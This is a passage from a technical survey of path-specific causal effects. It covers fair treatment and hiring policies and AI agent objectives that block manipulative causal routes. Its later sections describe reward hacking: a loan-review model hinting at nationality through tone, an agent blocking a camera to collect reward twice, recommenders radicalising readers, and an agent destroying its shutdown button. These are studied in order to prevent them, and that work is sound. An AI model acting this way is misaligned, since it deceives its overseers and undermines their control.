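Data on the agents and the patient cannot refute this assumption, because for any such decision process there is a model that fits it and satisfies the assumption. In the two-model counterexample with pneumonia and antibiotics, the assumption selects model two. It also requires the values of every variable to be ordered, and there is no obvious way to rank eight treatments or a patient's combination of vital signs. The noise terms must also be independent, which fails if a clinician notices something about the patient that nobody records.

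Triantafyllou and colleagues tested how much the order matters in a game where six agents try to spread out evenly over a network. Small errors in the agents' estimated behaviour did little harm, but a wrong order could make the estimates considerably worse.

Their second experiment used a sepsis simulator with a simulated clinician. They selected 9,197 alternative actions that would have raised the chance of a good outcome by at least 80 percentage points. On average, the clinician-specific effect fell as the clinician overrode the system less often. When the clinician never overrode it, this effect was zero, but the path-specific effect was still positive. The pattern was similar under five other randomly chosen orders, which suggests the averages are more reliable than the figure for any one patient.

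*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to the total effect of an action. As in Pearl's identity for a single mediator, the total effect equals the effect through all the agents' later actions minus the reverse effect through the patient's condition. In one simulated case, overriding the system at step 10 would have saved the patient with a probability of 82%. About 37 percentage points of this came through the later actions of the clinician and the system, and about 45 through the change in the patient's condition.

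They use the Shapley value to divide the agents' part between the clinician and the system, and suggest assigning blame based on the results. For example, if the clinician could not have predicted the system's responses, the clinician would receive 73.5% of the blame for not overriding it.

Another of their experiments shows a problem with using these shares to assign blame. A language model instructs two simulated robots to collect and deliver objects. When the experimenters make one robot pick up a different object, the language model changes its delivery instruction, and the robot follows it. The language model still receives a share of zero, because its instructions affect the reward only through the robot's actions, and the method credits those actions entirely to the robot. By the same rule, a manager who acts only by giving orders would receive no blame.

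## Choosing policies under limits on path-specific effects, from 2018

An estimated path-specific effect can be either the goal of a decision or a constraint on it. A doctor might look for the drug with the best chemical effect, leaving aside how easy it is to take. An employment agency might instead want to get as many people as possible into work, under the constraint that sex has almost no direct influence on who finds it.

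### Maximising the effect along chosen paths

A treatment rule f assigns each person a treatment f(C) based on their recorded characteristics C. The usual aim is to maximise the average of Y(f(C)). *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) proposes maximising

E[Y(f(C), M(a*))]

instead, which is the average outcome if people received the treatment that the rule assigns but their mediator responded to the reference treatment. With one decision, cross-world independence and no hidden common causes, this equals

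Σ_c Σ_m E[Y | A = f(c), M = m, C = c] P(m | a*, c) P(c).

For each c, the best rule picks the treatment with the largest sum over m.

This rule can differ from the one that is best in practice. In an invented example, 90% of patients take an older drug regularly, but only 40% take a new one regularly.

| | Survive with regular doses | Survive with irregular doses | Survive overall | Survive if 90% take it regularly |
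|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older drug | 80% | 60% | 78% | 78% |
| New drug | 90% | 50% | 66% | 86% |

The path-specific rule chooses the new drug because 86% is more than 78%. This is the right choice if a clinic can get patients to take the new drug as regularly as the older one, for example by supervising them. Otherwise only 66% of patients would survive.

We can estimate the 86% by reweighting the patients on the new drug. Those who take it regularly get a weight of 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, and the others get 0.1/0.6 = 0.17. When there are several decisions, we start with the last one and find the best treatment for each possible history. We then work backwards, assuming that doctors will choose the best treatment at every later decision.

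The results of such rules can be identified from data in fewer cases than the effects of fixed treatments. In the earlier blood-test example, the path-specific effect was identified for the whole population but not among people with the same test result. A rule that uses the test treats people with different test results differently, so the result of the rule is not identified either. Shpitser and Sherman (2018), in *Identification of Personalized Effects Associated with Causal Pathways*, give an identification algorithm and prove that it is complete if the rule can be any function of the recorded history.

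### Rules for HIV patients

Nabi, Kanki and Shpitser (2018), in *Estimation of Personalized Effects Associated With Causal Pathways*, applied this approach to data from more than 50,000 patients in the Nigerian HIV programme described earlier. Doctors chose among five drug combinations at the start and could change the treatment after six months. The outcome is the logarithm of the CD4 count, the number of certain immune cells per cubic millimetre of blood, which is normally between 500 and 1,500. The path-specific rules hold toxicity and adherence at their levels under a reference treatment. The table shows the average outcome estimated with each of four methods.

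| Method | Decisions | Actual prescriptions | Best rule for the total effect | Best path-specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-formula | 2 | 5.64 | 6.79 | 6.89 |
| Q-learning (backward regressions) | 2 | 5.64 | 6.89 | 7.34 |
| Value search (comparing simple rules) | 1 | 5.54 | 5.56 | 5.58 |
| G-estimation (modelling treatment differences) | 1 | 5.54 | 5.79 | 5.62 |

In three of the four rows, the path-specific rule has the higher value. Nabi and colleagues suggest that the chemically stronger drugs may be harder to take. However, the 95% intervals overlap widely, and G-estimation reverses the order. The estimates for two decisions are also hard to believe. With natural logarithms, 5.64 corresponds to a CD4 count of about 280 and 7.34 to about 1,540, which is above the normal range. A different choice among standard drugs is very unlikely to have such a large effect, so errors in the regression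 models may explain much of the apparent gain. Even if the estimates were correct, the last column would apply only if toxicity and adherence stayed at their reference levels.

The value search divides the five combinations into two groups and assigns the first group to patients whose CD4 count is below a threshold. The best threshold is 250 for the total effect and 550 for the path-specific effect, so for patients with counts between the two, the prescription depends on which effect is the goal.

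Dolmatov, Moodie and colleagues (2026), in *Semi- and non-parametric approaches to individualized treatment regimes*, define such rules with random draws of the mediators, so they do not have to assume cross-world independence. To hold one mediator at its reference level while others respond to the treatment, they make another strong assumption, that among people with the same covariates, the treatment's effect along the other paths does not depend on the value this mediator would have under the reference treatment. They recommend these rules only when the mediator is weakly related to the others. Adherence and toxicity would not meet this condition if side effects make patients skip doses.

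Dolmatov and colleagues' application concerns the total effect. Using records of 311,474 kidney transplants, they ask which patients could accept a kidney from a donor with hepatitis C. For 31% of patients, the 95% interval for the effect on survival includes zero, but only 3.63% received such a kidney. They conclude that more patients could have received one without shortening overall survival. That conclusion is too strong, because an interval that includes zero may also include serious harm.

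Their general method also lets an analyst subtract a cost that depends on the mediators, such as the expense of treating side effects. A large enough benefit can outweigh the cost of an effect along a path, whereas a limit rules the effect out regardless of the benefit.

### A limit that changes the decision

Let S be a sensitive feature such as sex or race, with values s and s*, and let A be the action that a policy f chooses. Write Y_f for the outcome under the policy. If S may influence the outcome only through M, the agency's problem is to choose f to

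maximise E[Y_f]

subject to ε₁ ≤ E[Y_f(s, M(s*))] − E[Y_f(s*)] ≤ ε₂.

The middle expression is the natural direct effect of S under the policy. It includes any influence of S on the action except the influence that passes through M. The agency sets the limits ε₁ and ε₂.

Suppose the agency must choose between arranging interviews and sending employers anonymous applications. There are equal numbers of men and women, and 60% of the men and 40% of the women hold a qualification. The table gives invented figures for how many find work.

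| | Interviews | Anonymous applications |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified men | 80% | 70% |
| Other men | 50% | 40% |
| Qualified women | 60% | 70% |
| Other women | 40% | 40% |

With interviews, 68% of men and 48% of women find work, an average of 58%. With anonymous applications, the figures are 58% and 52%, an average of 55%. Without a limit, the agency therefore chooses interviews.

We find the direct effect of being male by giving men the women's distribution of qualifications. With interviews, 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 50 = 62% of them would find work, 14 points more than the women's 48%. With anonymous applications, the direct effect is zero. If the agency limits this effect to 5 points in either direction, it must choose anonymous applications, although employment is then 3 points lower than with interviews. The remaining 6-point gap between men and women comes entirely from qualifications, which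 the limit doesn't apply to.

If the agency can choose the method at random for each person, it can do slightly better. Arranging interviews for 5/14 of people makes the direct effect exactly 5 points and raises employment to about 56.1%.

Employment would be even higher, at 60%, if the agency arranged interviews for men and sent anonymous applications for women. But sex would then directly determine the action. In *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2018) therefore limit the effect of S on both the action and the outcome.

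### Predictions from a "fair world"

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, had already applied such limits to predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. They look for the distribution p* that is closest to the real distribution p among those that keep the forbidden effect within the limits. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/p*) under p. With a finite dataset, the problem is to choose the model's parameters α to

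maximise the likelihood L(α)

subject to ε₁ ≤ ĝ(α) ≤ ε₂,

where ĝ is the estimated path-specific effect. Numerical optimisers can usually solve this. In a linear model without interactions, a limit on the direct effect applies to a single coefficient.

They tested the method on two datasets. The first covers defendants in Florida whom courts had assessed with COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk of reoffending. The second, Adult, covers 48,842 people and records whether each earns more than $50,000. The effects in the table are odds ratios, where 1 means no effect.

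| Dataset | Forbidden effect | Without limit | Limit | Accuracy without limit | Accuracy with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race on reoffending, directly | 1.3 | 0.95 to 1.05 | 67.8% | 66.4% |
| Adult | Sex on income, directly or through marital status | 3.16 | 0.95 to 1.05 | 82% | 72% |

Removing race from the COMPAS model reduced accuracy more, to 64.0%. Removing sex from the Adult model left accuracy at 82%, but the other variables could still carry the effect of sex through marital status.

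The 72% is a poor result, because predicting a low income for everyone in the Adult data would be right about 76% of the time. The large drop in accuracy is partly due to how the method handles new cases. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) describes the difficulty that new applicants come from the real world rather than the fair one. Nabi and Shpitser deal with this by averaging over every variable whose distribution the constraint changed. For the Adult data, this leaves only sex and baseline variables such as age and nationality. The prediction therefore ignores a person's education and occupation, even though the limit permits sex to act through them.

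A model may also appear to meet the limit only because its estimate of the effect is wrong. In a simulation where the true direct effect was about 3, Nabi and Shpitser fitted a wrong outcome model and forced the estimated effect to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. A more robust estimator, which did not need the outcome model to be correct, still gave an effect of 3.07.

### From predictions to policies

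Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser adjust only the models for S and M when choosing policies, and leave the models for actions and outcomes unchanged. The resulting rule again averages over a new person's S and M. In simulated data with two decisions, the forbidden effect on the outcome was 1.918, and they limited it to between −0.1 and 0.1.

| | Q-learning | Value search |
|---|---|---|
| Average outcome under the existing policy | 4.82 | 4.82 |
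| Best policy without limits | 7.22 | 7.62 |
| Best policy with limits | 6.10 | 6.27 |

The limits thus cost a little under half of the possible improvement.

They also used records of 5,278 COMPAS defendants, treating a high score as a decision to jail. Since the data contain no measure of benefit, they invented one:

- −1 for jailing someone,
- +1 for releasing someone who does not reoffend, and
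- −θ for releasing someone who does.

With these values, it is best to jail a person if their chance of reoffending exceeds 2/(1 + θ), which is two thirds when θ is 2 and a half when θ is 3. The best policies with and without limits both jail fewer people than the existing scores would when θ is between 2 and 3, and more when θ is above 3. For most values of θ, the limits narrow the racial gap in jailing but do not close it. Limiting the effect of race through prior convictions as well would narrow it further. Choosing θ is therefore also an ethical decision, which the path-specific limits do not settle.

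A policy can violate the limits even if the adjusted models for S and M meet them, although the article states otherwise. Suppose the employment agency has always sent anonymous applications. The direct effect in its data is zero, so the models for S and M need no adjustment. If a pilot study then shows that interviews get more people into work and the agency switches to them, the direct effect becomes 14 points. The proof treats the average outcome at each value of S, M and C as fixed, but a new policy can change it. The agency should calculate the effect separately under each policy it considers, as in the example.

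### When the forbidden effect is not identified

A limit is hard to enforce if data cannot determine the effect. In 2017, Zhang, Wu and Wu proposed removing arrows from the graph until the effect is identified. Nabi and Shpitser object that this amounts to "redefining success", because the predictions would be fair only in a graph that the analyst believes to be wrong. They suggest three alternatives:

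- **Record the hidden confounder**, or good proxies for it.
- **Limit a larger effect** that is identified and includes the forbidden paths. This works only if the effects along all the included paths have the same sign. If one path costs women 10 points and another gains them 10, the combined effect is zero and the limit has no force.
- **Limit the bounds** on the effect, using methods like those described earlier.

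An agency that uses bounds can be sure a policy complies only if the whole range lies within the limits. Suppose the direct effect is between 2 and 20 points for interviews and between −3 and 4 for anonymous applications. With a limit of 5 points in either direction, only anonymous applications are certain to comply. But bounds are often much wider, such as the range of −24 to 76 points calculated earlier for the training programme. With a limit of 5 points, a policy with such bounds would be rejected even if its true effect were zero.

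If a recanting witness prevents identification of the path-specific effect, an agency could instead limit the controlled direct effect at each value of M, which Miles and colleagues note is still identifiable. The requirement then becomes that sex must make little difference when an intervention sets everyone's qualifications to the same level.

### What an average limit can hide

A policy can satisfy a limit on an average effect by favouring men in some groups and women in others. This can happen even when nobody intends it. Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, use Lagrange multipliers to derive formulas for the most accurate predictor that meets a path-specific limit. For squared error and a limit of zero, the idea is to start with the unconstrained predictor g₀ and subtract a multiple of a weight D:

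g = g₀ − λD,  λ = E[D g₀] / E[D²].

The weight D makes the average of D × g equal to the direct effect of S on the prediction. Without other covariates, D is P(m | s*) / (P(s) P(m | s)) for people with S = s and −1/P(s*) for people with S = s*.

The firm in the earlier example ignored qualifications and hired 50% of men and 40% of women. If there are equal numbers of men and women, and the shares of qualified applicants are the same as before, D is 4/3 for qualified men, 3 for unqualified men and −2 for women. This makes λ about 0.023.

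| | Original prediction | Adjusted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified men | 50% | 46.9% |
| Other men | 50% | 43.1% |
| Women, qualified or not | 40% | 44.6% |

The average direct effect is now zero, because 0.4 × 46.9 + 0.6 × 43.1 is 44.6. But qualified men still have a 2.3-point advantage over qualified women, while other men have a 1.5-point disadvantage. A firm that used these numbers as hiring rates would meet the limit and still treat men and women differently at each level of qualification. Separate limits for each level would prevent this.

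Separate limits still would not guarantee that each applicant is treated fairly. If a firm hires 45% of qualified men and 45% of qualified women, sex might make no difference to anyone, or it might be that 45% of the qualified applicants would be hired only if they were men and another 45% only if they were women. It is impossible to tell from hiring rates which is true, for the same reason that a trial cannot show how many people a treatment helps. When software makes the decision, however, the firm can rerun each application with only the recorded sex changed and check whether the decision changes.

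## An agent objective that counts only approved causal routes, from 2022

A designer may also want to limit the routes by which an AI system's own actions earn it a reward. For example, a system that recommends news articles can get more clicks by showing readers what they like, or by changing their views until their clicks become easier to predict. A designer who approves only of the first could reward the system for the path-specific effect of its recommendations on clicks, which excludes any effect through readers' views.

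### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph in which some nodes are an agent's decisions and others are utilities, the quantities whose sum the agent maximises. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) used these diagrams to find which variables an agent could have an incentive to observe or control. Researchers still use them, for example to state the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows (*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, 2026).

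*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive on a variable X if, under every optimal policy, setting X to the value it would have had after some other decision would change the agent's expected utility, with everything else about the decision unchanged. This change in expected utility is a natural indirect effect of the decision through X.

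Suppose a system recommends either a calm or an angry article on Monday, and the reader's views then affect their clicks on Tuesday. The figures are invented.

| Monday's article | Chance of a click on Monday | Reader's views on Tuesday | Chance of a click on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 60% | Moderate | 60% |
| Angry | 50% | Extreme | 90% |

The angry article gets 1.4 clicks on average and the calm one 1.2, so the optimal policy recommends the angry one. If the reader's views had stayed moderate, the angry article would have gotten only 1.1 clicks. The system therefore has an incentive to control the reader's views.

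Everitt and colleagues proved that some equations consistent with a diagram create such an incentive on X if and only if a directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility. The diagram does not show how strong the incentive is. The reader's original views also affect clicks, but the system can't change them, so it has no incentive to control them.

### The path-specific objective

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides the agent's environment into a delicate state Z and the remaining state S. A state is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate actions could easily harm it. Readers' political views are an example, because it may be unethical for a company to decide which views are best. Another is the software that calculates the agent's reward, since an agent that modified it could also remove any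 penalty for doing so. Leaving Z out of the reward is not enough to protect Z, because the system in the example is rewarded only for clicks but still benefits from making readers' views extreme.

At each step t, the agent observes both parts of the state, S_t and Z_t, and takes an action A_t. All three then influence S_{t+1} and Z_{t+1}. Let Y be the total reward. To evaluate one action, Farquhar and colleagues assume a fixed policy for all later actions, so only one decision remains. From that step on, they block every arrow from an action or from S into Z. As in Pearl's definition, a blocked arrow transmits the value its source would have had under the baseline action a*.

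All routes from the action to Z pass through a blocked arrow, so Z develops as it would have after a*. The objective is therefore the average of

Y(a, Z(a*)) − Y(a*),

where Z stands for the whole future course of the delicate state. This is the natural direct effect of the action, with Z as the mediator. The second term is the same for every a, so the agent only has to maximise the first.

An agent that is optimal for this objective is also optimal for the ordinary reward in the modified graph. That graph has no directed path from the action to Z, so it has none from the action through Z to a reward. By the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, the agent therefore has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

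If the calm article is the baseline, it scores 1.2 clicks under the objective. The angry article scores 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 clicks, because the calculation keeps the reader's views moderate. The system now recommends the calm article.

But if 70% of readers clicked on the angry article on Monday, its value would be 1.3, so the system would recommend it, and readers' views would become extreme as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore consider their method safe only if Z is also stable, meaning that actions taken for other reasons are unlikely to harm it. They note that stability is hard to prove.

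*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, 2023) applies path-specific objectives to two simple games in which agents can gain by deceiving, blocking the paths that create an incentive to deceive. It also tests a different method, which monitors an agent's policy and replaces it with a safe one if necessary.

### Why experiments cannot determine the objective

Experiments can determine the objective for rewards that arrive one step after the action. If the noise terms are independent, the expected reward given the current state is

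Σ_s Σ_z E[Y(a, s, z)] P(S₁(a) = s) P(Z₁(a*) = z).

Trying action a gives the distribution of S₁, and trying a* gives the distribution of Z₁.

This no longer works from the second step on. S₁ influences later rewards, so it must take its value under a. But it also influences Z₂, which must take its value under a*, and that requires the value of S₁ under a*. S₁ is therefore a recanting witness by the 2005 criterion of Avin and colleagues, because open paths lead from A to S₁ and from S₁ to Y, while the path from S₁ through Z₂ to Y is blocked. Even unlimited experiments on these variables do not identify the objective.

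Farquhar and colleagues reach the same conclusion but state the criterion backwards. Under the 2005 theorem, an effect cannot be identified if there is such a variable. They write that it cannot be identified if and only if there is no such variable, but their own example of S₁ only makes sense under the 2005 criterion.

The problem usually remains even if S doesn't directly influence Z. The agent's next action A₁ normally depends on S₁ and may change Z₂, so S₁ → A₁ → Z₂ → Y is another blocked path. The clinician-specific effects studied by Triantafyllou and colleagues have the same one-step limit, even with experimental data.

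### Two environments with different best actions

The two models in Avin and colleagues' proof also show how this affects an agent's choices. Suppose a news site offers each reader a newsletter, either discreetly (action 0, the baseline) or in a pop-up (action 1). The variables are as follows.

- S is 1 if the reader signs up.
- Z is 1 if the reader becomes keen on politics, which happens to everyone who signs up and nobody else.
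- Y is 1 if the reader renews their subscription. Everyone who gets the newsletter or is keen on politics renews, and so do half of the others.

S replaces pneumonia in the earlier version, Z replaces antibiotics and Y replaces nausea. Two thirds of readers sign up after the discreet offer, but only one third after the pop-up. In environment one, the third who would ignore the discreet offer sign up after the pop-up, and everyone else declines. In environment two, a third of readers sign up only after the discreet offer, and the rest make the same choice after either offer. No experiment on the offer, the newsletter or readers' interest in politics can distinguish these environments.

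The path-specific objective values the pop-up by combining the sign-ups that the pop-up would produce with the interest in politics that the discreet offer would produce. By the same calculation as for nausea, the pop-up is worth 1 in environment one and 5/6 in environment two, and the discreet offer is worth 5/6 in both.

Now suppose that each pop-up harms the site as much as losing 0.05 renewals. In environment one, the pop-up is better, at 0.95 compared with 0.83 for the discreet offer. In environment two, the discreet offer is better, because the pop-up is worth only 0.78. An agent that learns from experience receives the same data in both environments, so it can't determine which action is better.

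An agent that maximises ordinary reward does not have this problem. In both environments, only two thirds of readers actually renew after the pop-up, so this agent would always choose the discreet offer.

### Simulators, assumptions and bounds

Designers can calculate the objective directly in a simulator if they know how the noise enters its equations. They run the simulator with the baseline action and record Z at each step. They then run it again with the same random numbers and the action they want to evaluate, replacing Z at each step with the recorded value. This is practical for a computer game, whose programmers wrote the equations. It is much less useful for a simulator fitted to data about real readers, because simulators of environments one and two would fit the data equally well.

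The designers could also make a stronger assumption. In the newsletter example, the value of the pop-up before its cost is 5/6 plus half the share of readers whom only the pop-up would win over. It is therefore worth its cost if this share exceeds 10%. Triantafyllou and colleagues give a formula for such shares under noise monotonicity. Applied to two values of S, it makes the probability that S(0) = s and S(1) = s′ equal to

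max(0, min[P(S(0) ≤ s), P(S(1) ≤ s′)] − max[P(S(0) < s), P(S(1) < s′)]).

For s = 0 and s′ = 1, the difference is 1/3 − 2/3, which is negative, so the share is zero and the agent should make the discreet offer. If S(0) and S(1) are instead independent, the share is again 1/9, or about 11%, and the pop-up is slightly better. So the best action depends on an assumption that no experiment here can test.

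Without either assumption, the share could be anything from zero to a third. The pop-up is then worth between 0.78 and 0.95 after its cost, while the discreet offer is worth 0.83. An agent that maximises its worst-case result would make the discreet offer. An agent that limits its possible loss compared with the best action could instead show the pop-up to a random 70% of readers, which would lose 0.035 in either environment.

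Bounds are harder to calculate over many steps. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) gives formulas that bound the probability that an agent's environment would have reached a given state if the agent had acted differently in a recorded sequence. Without these formulas, a computer would have to consider every way the noise could determine the next state, and with ten states and two actions there are 10²⁰ ways. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends the formulas to environments whose transition probabilities are estimated with a margin of error.

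They note that such bounds tend to be loose without further assumptions, sometimes running from 0 to 1, and that the uncertainty compounds from step to step. They therefore add two assumptions. One, counterfactual stability, allows a different outcome only if that outcome has become more likely relative to the one that occurred. A reader who ignored the discreet offer would then also ignore the pop-up, because the pop-up makes signing up less likely. This assumption rules out environment one, which the data alone do not. The bounds are also on a different quantity from the one in the path-specific objective, so designers would have to adapt them before using them to train an agent.

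### Drawing the delicate state at random

Farquhar and colleagues also suggest estimating the objective by drawing Z from a forecast of how Z would develop under a baseline policy. This removes the incentive to control Z, because the value drawn does not depend on the action. But if the draw is independent of the noise that determines S, the agent maximises an interventional effect of the kind that VanderWeele, Vansteelandt and Robins defined in 2014, rather than the path-specific effect.

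In the newsletter example, two thirds of readers become keen on politics under the baseline, and suppose a lottery decides which ones. With the pop-up, a third of readers sign up, and the lottery makes two thirds of the others keen on politics. This leaves 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 of readers who neither sign up nor become keen. Half of them renew, so the renewal rate is 8/9 in both environments. With the discreet offer, only 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of readers do neither, so the rate is 17/18.

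The table compares the values of the two actions after the cost of the pop-up.

| Method | Pop-up | Discreet offer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objective, environment one | 95.0% | 83.3% | Pop-up |
| Path-specific objective, environment two | 78.3% | 83.3% | Discreet offer |
| Random draws for both actions | 83.9% | 94.4% | Discreet offer |
| Random draws for the pop-up only | 83.9% | 83.3% | Pop-up |

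With random draws for both actions, the agent makes the discreet offer in both environments, which is the wrong choice in environment one. More data would not correct this. The draws overstate the discreet offer's true renewal rate of 83.3% because the lottery makes some readers without the newsletter keen on politics. Being keen on politics can change the decision to renew only for readers without the newsletter.

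In the last row, the designer uses draws for the pop-up but the observed renewal rate for the baseline, which reverses the agent's choice in both environments. This shortcut seems natural because the true value of the baseline action is known. The same problem can arise in a perfect simulator if the designer uses new random numbers for the second run.

### Leaving out later rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose an objective that requires no counterfactuals. MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". It is meant to prevent reward hacking over several steps, in which an agent prepares on one step to earn a high reward later in a way its designers would not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the sum of present and future rewards. A MONA agent instead chooses each action to maximise

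immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later.

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to show that a MONA agent has an instrumental control incentive on the state immediately after its action, on the immediate reward and on the approval. It has none on later states or rewards, because no path leads from them to anything in its objective. In the graph, the path-specific objective blocks the route from the action to Z, while MONA removes the later rewards that Z would lead to. With MONA, the trainer needs only the reward and the approval for the action the agent took, and doesn't need to know how Z would have developed after a different action.

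MONA also removes later rewards that come through routes the designer approves of, so the agent considers later effects only through the overseer's approval. In the article example, a MONA agent with no approval term recommends the calm article, because it gets more clicks on Monday. If the overseer bases approval on the clicks expected on Tuesday, the agent recommends the angry one.

MONA's effectiveness depends heavily on the overseer's approval. A theorem in the article shows that if the approval equals the future reward that an optimal policy would earn, a MONA agent also learns a policy that is optimal for the ordinary reward. When that reward is badly specified, this policy can include the reward hacking that MONA is supposed to prevent.

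One of the experiments used a language model that reviewed invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the new text to decide whether to grant the loan. By design, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model hinted at nationality through its tone. For example, it described the same finances more sceptically when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. After training with MONA, changing the nationality made little difference to its performance.

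The hints came back when the approval depended on outcomes. In this version, a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval for the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that an overseer should judge whether a plan seems good rather than its actual results. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) examines how to construct the approval. It reproduces another of the original experiments, in which an agent can block a camera to collect its reward twice, and adds several kinds of approval that a model learns from data.

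MONA does not prevent reward hacking that takes only one step, and the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. The agent could also begin a longer reward hack by accident if the first step earns a high immediate reward. The method may reduce performance too, because the agent will not learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned a move that the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, which expert players at first took for a mistake.

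## Choosing the baseline for the blocked routes

A designer has to choose a baseline before calculating a path-specific objective, because the baseline determines how the delicate state behaves in the calculation. The natural direct effect of the training programme depended on how much homework students did without the programme, and an agent's best action can likewise depend on the baseline.

The choice of baseline doesn't always change which action is best. In the example of the two news articles, the calm article scored 1.2 clicks and the angry one 1.1 when the calm article was the baseline. If the angry article is the baseline, the reader has extreme views in both calculations, and the scores rise to 1.5 and 1.4. The calm article still scores 0.1 higher, because the reader's views add the same number of clicks on Tuesday whichever article the reader saw on Monday. The baseline can change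 the best action only if the action and the delicate state interact.

### Three ways to fill in the delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three baselines. Let s_t and z_t be the current values of the ordinary and delicate states, and let z* be the value the calculation uses for the delicate state n steps later. The symbol ~ means "drawn from".

- **A trusted default policy f\*:** z* ~ P(Z_{t+n} | s_t, z_t, f*)
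- **An assumed rule q for how the state changes:** z* ~ q(Z_{t+n} | s_t, z_t)
- **The present state, frozen:** z* = z_t

They consider the default policy the most principled choice. For one step ahead, its formula is

P(Z_{t+1} = z | s_t, z_t, f*) = Σ_a f*(a | s_t, z_t) P(Z_{t+1} = z | s_t, z_t, a),

where f*(a | s_t, z_t) is the probability that the default policy takes action a. For later steps, the designer repeats the calculation from each state that could follow. This requires a good simulator of the whole environment as well as a default policy that deserves trust.

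An assumed rule requires only a forecast of the delicate state, such as that people's interest in their favourite topics grows slightly each month. If the forecast is wrong, the agent plans for preferences that its users won't have. Freezing the state requires only a record of its present value, but works badly if the state would change a lot anyway. A system that planned several years of books for a six-year-old this way would still be using the child's current tastes to choose books for age ten.

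For all three baselines, z* must not depend, even indirectly, on the action the agent is evaluating. Suppose a news site estimated its readers' "default" views by surveying them after they read the recommended articles. Angry articles would change the answers, so the recommender could again gain by changing readers' views. If z* comes from the agent's own policy and changes with its actions, the objective is the ordinary one.

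Farquhar and colleagues add that z* should not depend on the agent's current policy either, because if it did, the usual proofs that a learning algorithm converges would not apply. An earlier proposal has this dependence. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016) formalised an idea of Chris Olah's in which the agent chooses a probability for each action, and those probabilities determine the distribution of Z. The choice is optimal if no other action would score higher with that distribution held fixed. In Taylor's example, Z is whether someone presses the agent's shutdown button.

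| Action | Is the button pressed? | Score if not pressed | Score if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | No | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

No single action is optimal. If the agent always shuts down, nobody presses the button, and making 10 paperclips would score more. If it always makes 10 paperclips, someone presses the button, and shutting down would score more. The only solution is to choose each action half of the time, which gives both an expected score of 5. In reality both score zero, because the button is never in the state the chosen action needs to score.

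A fixed baseline avoids this circularity. If the baseline is that nobody presses the button, the agent makes 10 paperclips and leaves the button alone. If the baseline is that somebody presses it, the agent shuts down at once.

### A person on the short path

Farquhar and colleagues test the frozen baseline in a small game in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The delicate state is the position of a person who starts on the short path beside a river.

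| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, game ends | Reward 1, game ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, game ends |
| Push the person | Person falls into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person and then takes the short path, for a total reward of 10. The path-specific agent calculates every reward as if the person stayed on the path. The short path is then worth nothing, so the agent takes the long path and gets 1.

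The designer could also have stopped the ordinary agent with a penalty of 11 for a push. Farquhar and colleagues use this penalty to check the results, but their method is meant for cases where nobody knows the right penalty. They also tested an agent that had a 10% chance of acting at random at each step.

| Agent | Average reward | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | −1 |
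| Path-specific | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random actions | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The last agent sometimes pushes the person by accident. It then freezes the new position, finds that the short path is open, and follows it to get a reward of 10. (An exact calculation gives 1.30 if the random action can be the one the agent intended and 1.45 if it can't, so the reported 1.43 fits the second case better.) If the designer had frozen the person's original position for the whole game, the agent would still have taken the long path after the accident. With either baseline, the agent has no reason to help the person out of the river.

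Now suppose that the default policy pushes people out of the way, so the calculation assumes the person is in the river from the start. The short path then appears to be worth 10 and the long path 1. Pushing the person first also appears to earn 10, but one step later, so an agent with even a slight preference for early rewards immediately tries the short path. It can't get through because the person is still standing there. The same thing happens at every step, so the agent never earns anything.

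The agent has no instrumental control incentive on the person's position under either baseline. The theorem behind path-specific objectives guarantees only this, so a bad baseline can still make the agent useless.

### Inaction and stepwise baselines

Researchers who study side effects had already run into the problem of choosing a baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, consider agents that maximise

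reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state),

where d measures how far the two states differ and β sets the size of the penalty. They compare three baseline states:

- the **starting state**,
- the **inaction** baseline, which is the state that would exist now if the agent had done nothing since the start, and
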